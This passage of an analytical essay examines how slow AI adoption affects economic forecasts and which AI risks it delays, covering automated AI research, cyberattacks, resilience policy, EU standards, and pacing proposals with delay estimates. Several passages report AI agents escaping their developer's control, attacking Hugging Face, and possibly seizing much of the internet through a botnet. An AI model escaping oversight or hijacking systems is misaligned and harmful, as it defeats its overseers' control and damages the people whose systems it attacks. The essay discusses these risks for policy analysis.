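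The forecaster should then estimate how much of each coordination-heavy task is converting a partner's data, and count that part with the stand-alone tasks, because AI can do it without the partner's help. In construction, this could move a lot of work out of the slow group, because contractors spend so much effort copying details from drawings. It would move less in health care, where hospitals can already receive most records but doctors often can't use them.

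New firms can shorten the remaining delays if customers can switch to them from existing firms. A forecaster should check whether customers can switch, whether new firms need a licence, expensive equipment or a long record of finished work, and whether a firm like Katerra has already tried and failed. If AI makes very large firms easier to coordinate, new firms will enter faster than in the past.

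Suppose a forecaster expects AI eventually to triple output in every task. She initially puts 50% of the economy's tasks in the stand-alone group, with a 5-year delay, 30% in the group that needs reorganisation, with a 10-year delay, and 20% in the coordination-heavy group, with a 20-year delay. She then moves half of the coordination-heavy tasks to the stand-alone group to allow for AI as a connector and for new firms. For simplicity, each gain arrives all at once when its delay ends.

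| Rise in total output after | First sorting, elasticity 0.5 | After the move, elasticity 0.5 | First sorting, elasticity 0.3 | After the move, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 years | 2.1 times | 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 20 years | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |

After ten years, moving a tenth of the economy out of the slow group changes the forecast about as much as switching between the two elasticities. Economists may take decades to estimate the elasticity precisely, but a forecaster can investigate now which work belongs in the slow group, by watching an estimator or a discharge nurse work and asking which steps have to wait for someone else.

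The forecaster should also write down what each delay assumes, with a figure and a date, so that nobody can explain away a wrong forecast as defenders of RAND's 2005 forecast could. For example, if AI is working as a connector, insurers' systems should be deciding most routine prior authorisation requests by 2030 without anyone retyping information. If they aren't, she should lengthen the delay for similar tasks, and if they reach that point by 2028, she should shorten it.

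## Does slow adoption give more time to make AI safe?

Slow adoption gives people more time to deal with risks that arise only when many organisations use AI, such as mass unemployment, but not with risks that one company or attacker can create alone. An AI company can use its newest model to help build the next one even if no hospital or builder buys it, and criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that doesn't use AI itself.

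### Which risks depend on adoption

| Risk | Who has to adopt AI | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job loss | Thousands of employers | Yes, unless new firms replace the old ones |
| Public services that can't run without AI | Many public bodies | Partly |
| AI research that speeds itself up | One company | No |
| AI agents that escape their developer's control | One company | No, though it may limit the damage |
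| Cyberattacks that use AI | One attacker | No, and it may make them more harmful |
| A biological attack planned with AI's help | One small group | No, but the laboratory work takes time |

An insurer can't replace its claims staff with AI until it has reorganised how it handles claims, and many other employers have to do something similar before unemployment rises across a country. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts this argument, although he worries far more than they do about AI's dangers. Thompson points out that American economic growth has been about average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

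This delay is less dependable where customers can leave, as London's dockers found when trade moved to other ports. A new insurer with few staff could take customers from older ones in the same way.

Public officials may come to rely on AI before anyone in charge has decided that they should. A council may need years to rebuild its benefits system around AI, but a caseworker can start asking a chatbot for advice tomorrow. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

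Slow adoption may limit the damage from an AI system that its developer can't control, since a system that nobody has connected to the power grid would have a harder time switching it off. But AI agents can also break into systems that nobody connected them to, as they did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of the company whose agents carried out the attack, but writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

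### AI research inside one company

AI companies have few of the problems that held back BIM and health records. They own their code, choose their own data formats and can tell all their staff to use the same tools. They also keep the benefit of any improvement, so they don't have to pay partners to take part. The AI Futures Project says that these companies also face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI, so little stops them from using a new model at once. They still need chips and time for experiments, but neither requires hundreds of other firms to change how they work.

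The leading AI companies already hand a lot of work to AI. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote 80% of the company's production code, according to Stan's *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

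The amount of code and days of work are poor measures of research, because a long program can be useless. Anthropic has tried to measure research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. That figure depends on what Anthropic counts as leading, so outsiders will find changes in it more informative than its level.

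A better measure is how fast the models improve. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. METR estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

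If engineers produce eight times as much code while models improve about twice as fast, something other than code is probably limiting progress. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, so the comparison is rough. But we would expect this pattern if choosing experiments and waiting for results were weak links inside the company.

Tests of AI as an independent researcher support the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gains. This early version of the test used only one human invention for comparison, so the score could be quite different with another.

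The two findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research a lot without being able to do it alone. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Technical primer* (2026) that agents now write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set priorities and judge the results. The institute warns that faster progress could outrun developers' ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards.

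Specialists disagree about how far the process will go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on an expert workshop in July 2025, found that these disagreements rest partly on different assumptions and tried to identify evidence that would help settle them. Slow adoption elsewhere could still affect the outcome if disappointing sales left AI companies with less money to spend on chips.

### Why attackers can move first

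An attacker can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan expect most organisations to take years to adopt AI, but they accept that attackers don't have to go through the same process.

Defenders often depend on several organizations to fix a flaw. Suppose an AI system finds one in a free program that forms part of a hospital's record software. The volunteers who maintain the program have to confirm the flaw and write a fix. The record software's vendor then has to add the fix, and the hospital has to test the new version with its laboratory equipment before installing it. An attacker can exploit the flaw at any hospital where one of these steps is unfinished.

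If 100 hospitals use the program and each independently has a 95% chance of installing the fix in time, five will be exposed on average. The chance that all 100 are safe is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a defence that works nearly everywhere can still leave an attacker several targets.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in important software. Kapoor and Narayanan say such efforts are important but not enough on their own. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, because many are poorly defended.

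Finding more flaws helps defenders only if somebody writes the fixes and users install them. To learn whether defenders are losing, researchers would have to compare the time from report to installed fix with the time from report to first attack, separately for serious and minor flaws.

AI helps defenders too, especially those that control their own software. A large technology company can use AI to find a flaw, write the fix and update its users' software automatically, so this kind of defence works almost like a stand-alone tool. The gap between attack and defence is widest where the software has many owners or the user has to install the fix by hand, as in many hospitals.

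### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should put most of their effort into *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which means restricting who may build, release or use dangerous AI to keep it out of the wrong hands.

They argue mainly that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. It has partly worked for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since its core techniques are well known and openly available models are only months behind the best private ones. Governments would therefore need ever stricter controls on research and publication to keep the restrictions working. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still undo them, and the harm would be worse in a society that had neglected its other defences.

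They also argue that resilience has worked before. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. The response was to pay people to report flaws, build safer browsers, test software automatically and improve how companies issued fixes. Programs that find flaws far faster than people can have been free to download for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

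Resilience is hard to achieve because it requires so much coordination. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs action from many more people than nonproliferation does. Congress has to pay for it, government agencies have to cooperate, and schools, hospitals, power companies and small public bodies have to use the help. They call the American government's record on this underwhelming and blame procedures and veto points that have accumulated over years. They would rather repair that process than avoid it, but they don't show that this can be done in the time available.

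Restrictions and resilience can support each other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing a model before its release could help defenders by giving them time to prepare. A few months' warning is much more useful to a software company that can issue a fix in a week than to a hospital that takes a year to replace a system, unless somebody pays for the hospital to start sooner.

Governments can also choose defences that need fewer people to act. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better checks on orders for synthetic biological materials. Far fewer companies sell synthetic DNA than run hospitals, so getting the sellers to agree on a check should be easier than preparing every hospital for an outbreak.

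### Safety rules can stall too

Many AI safety rules are themselves shared standards. They require different organisations to use the same definitions, tests and deadlines, so they can stall for the same reasons as BIM.

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example. It sets general requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

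The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, which would have left companies with legal duties but no agreed way to meet them. Because the standard was late, the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The rules for uses such as recruitment moved to December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI inside products such as toys moved to August 2028. Postponement may still have been better than enforcing the rules without standards, which could have led companies to produce paperwork that changed nothing, as many British teams did under the BIM mandate.

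These standards are hard to write because they cover so much. Committees have to agree on how much bias is acceptable in a recruitment tool and what data to measure it on, which is harder than checking the length of a shipping container. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to a much smaller group of large developers. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice for them in about ten months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, which shows that agreement isn't guaranteed even in a small group.

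California and New York have set different deadlines for reporting AI accidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, with a much shorter limit if lives are in immediate danger. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article on the act.

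The difference in deadlines is a small problem because a developer can report to both states within 72 hours, and only a few companies are large enough for the laws to apply. Different definitions of an incident would matter more, just as different meanings of "width" do in a building model. If one state counts any agent that escapes its test environment and another counts only escapes that cause harm, nobody can meaningfully combine their counts. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That would let states respond quickly to new risks, but regulators would still need common definitions to learn from one another's cases.

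Labels that show where an image or video came from need many more organisations to cooperate. Content Credentials, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. For the label to reach a viewer, the AI tool must add it, the editing program must keep it, the social network must preserve it and the viewer's app must display it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only about 41% of labels will reach the viewer.

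The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 by uploading a labelled AI video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers in any way that the video wasn't real. Some developers also hide a watermark in the image, which survives some kinds of editing, but the platform still has to check for it. Someone who wants to deceive people can use an AI tool that adds no label, so the absence of a label proves little until nearly every honest source uses one. As with the barcode, partial adoption has some value, but viewers benefit late.

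### Pacing a few AI companies

Only a few companies build the most capable models, which should make it easier for them to agree to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They argue that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

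But if every AI company agrees to slow down, each one gains by secretly speeding up, whereas a firm gains nothing by leaving a data format that everyone else on its project uses. A small group of companies can negotiate a slowdown quickly, but it also has to check that its members comply. Amodei therefore proposes that companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies would also need governments' help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

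In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, let outsiders test it and let evaluators work inside the company. The legislation would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and how fast frontier development proceeds more generally. For example, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

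Anthropic has also chosen on its own to delay its next model's *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails. OpenAI's chief scientist had already called for international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

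Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where ASI means superintelligence, gives separate estimates.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
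| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

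The training delay gains so little time because the company's staff and agents keep doing research with existing models, and whatever they discover in those six weeks goes into the next model. A waiting period gains more because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next, although researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI development will speed up, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The estimates for waiting periods assume that every model has one during the acceleration, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment at one company.

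Two or three days is also the wrong measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, because Anthropic wanted to better protect and align its next model, and six weeks may be enough to do some of that work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can be a large sacrifice for Anthropic and still give the rest of the world almost no extra time.

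These measures would give much less time than their supporters want. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add about four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude, for which the waits would total only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

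Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would require slowing AI down for many years. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most and considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. The history of slow standards does little to settle that, but it does suggest that two governments with few companies to supervise could agree on something narrow fairly quickly. The United States and China have taken a first step by arranging a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

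### Planning with a lag

On the optimistic view, slow adoption gives people time to prepare for AI. Schools can change what they teach, and governments can see which jobs disappear first before deciding how to help. Late adopters can also learn from early ones. If the first hospitals to use an AI summary tool find that it drops warnings about allergies, others can ask for a better tool before they buy one. Harm would also tend to appear in one place at a time, where people can notice it and stop. This argument is strong for risks that grow with adoption, but only if people use the time, and they may not. The American government, for example, let years pass before it enforced its ban on information blocking.

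Pessimistic planning starts from the fact that AI companies don't wait for the rest of the economy. Suppose a hospital always runs security software that is three years old. If AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before, the hospital faces attackers with the equivalent of six years of progress at the earlier rate. Slow adoption then leaves society's defences further behind without slowing the attackers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The EU's standards and the American rules on health records have been similarly slow.

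Each argument is right about different risks, so a planner shouldn't apply one to all of them. A labour ministry can reasonably count on several years before AI changes most workplaces, and should use them. A researcher who works on controlling advanced AI should assume that the companies' progress sets the deadline. A hospital's security team has the least reason to welcome slow adoption, because attackers can use a flaw for as long as the vendor takes to deliver a fix.
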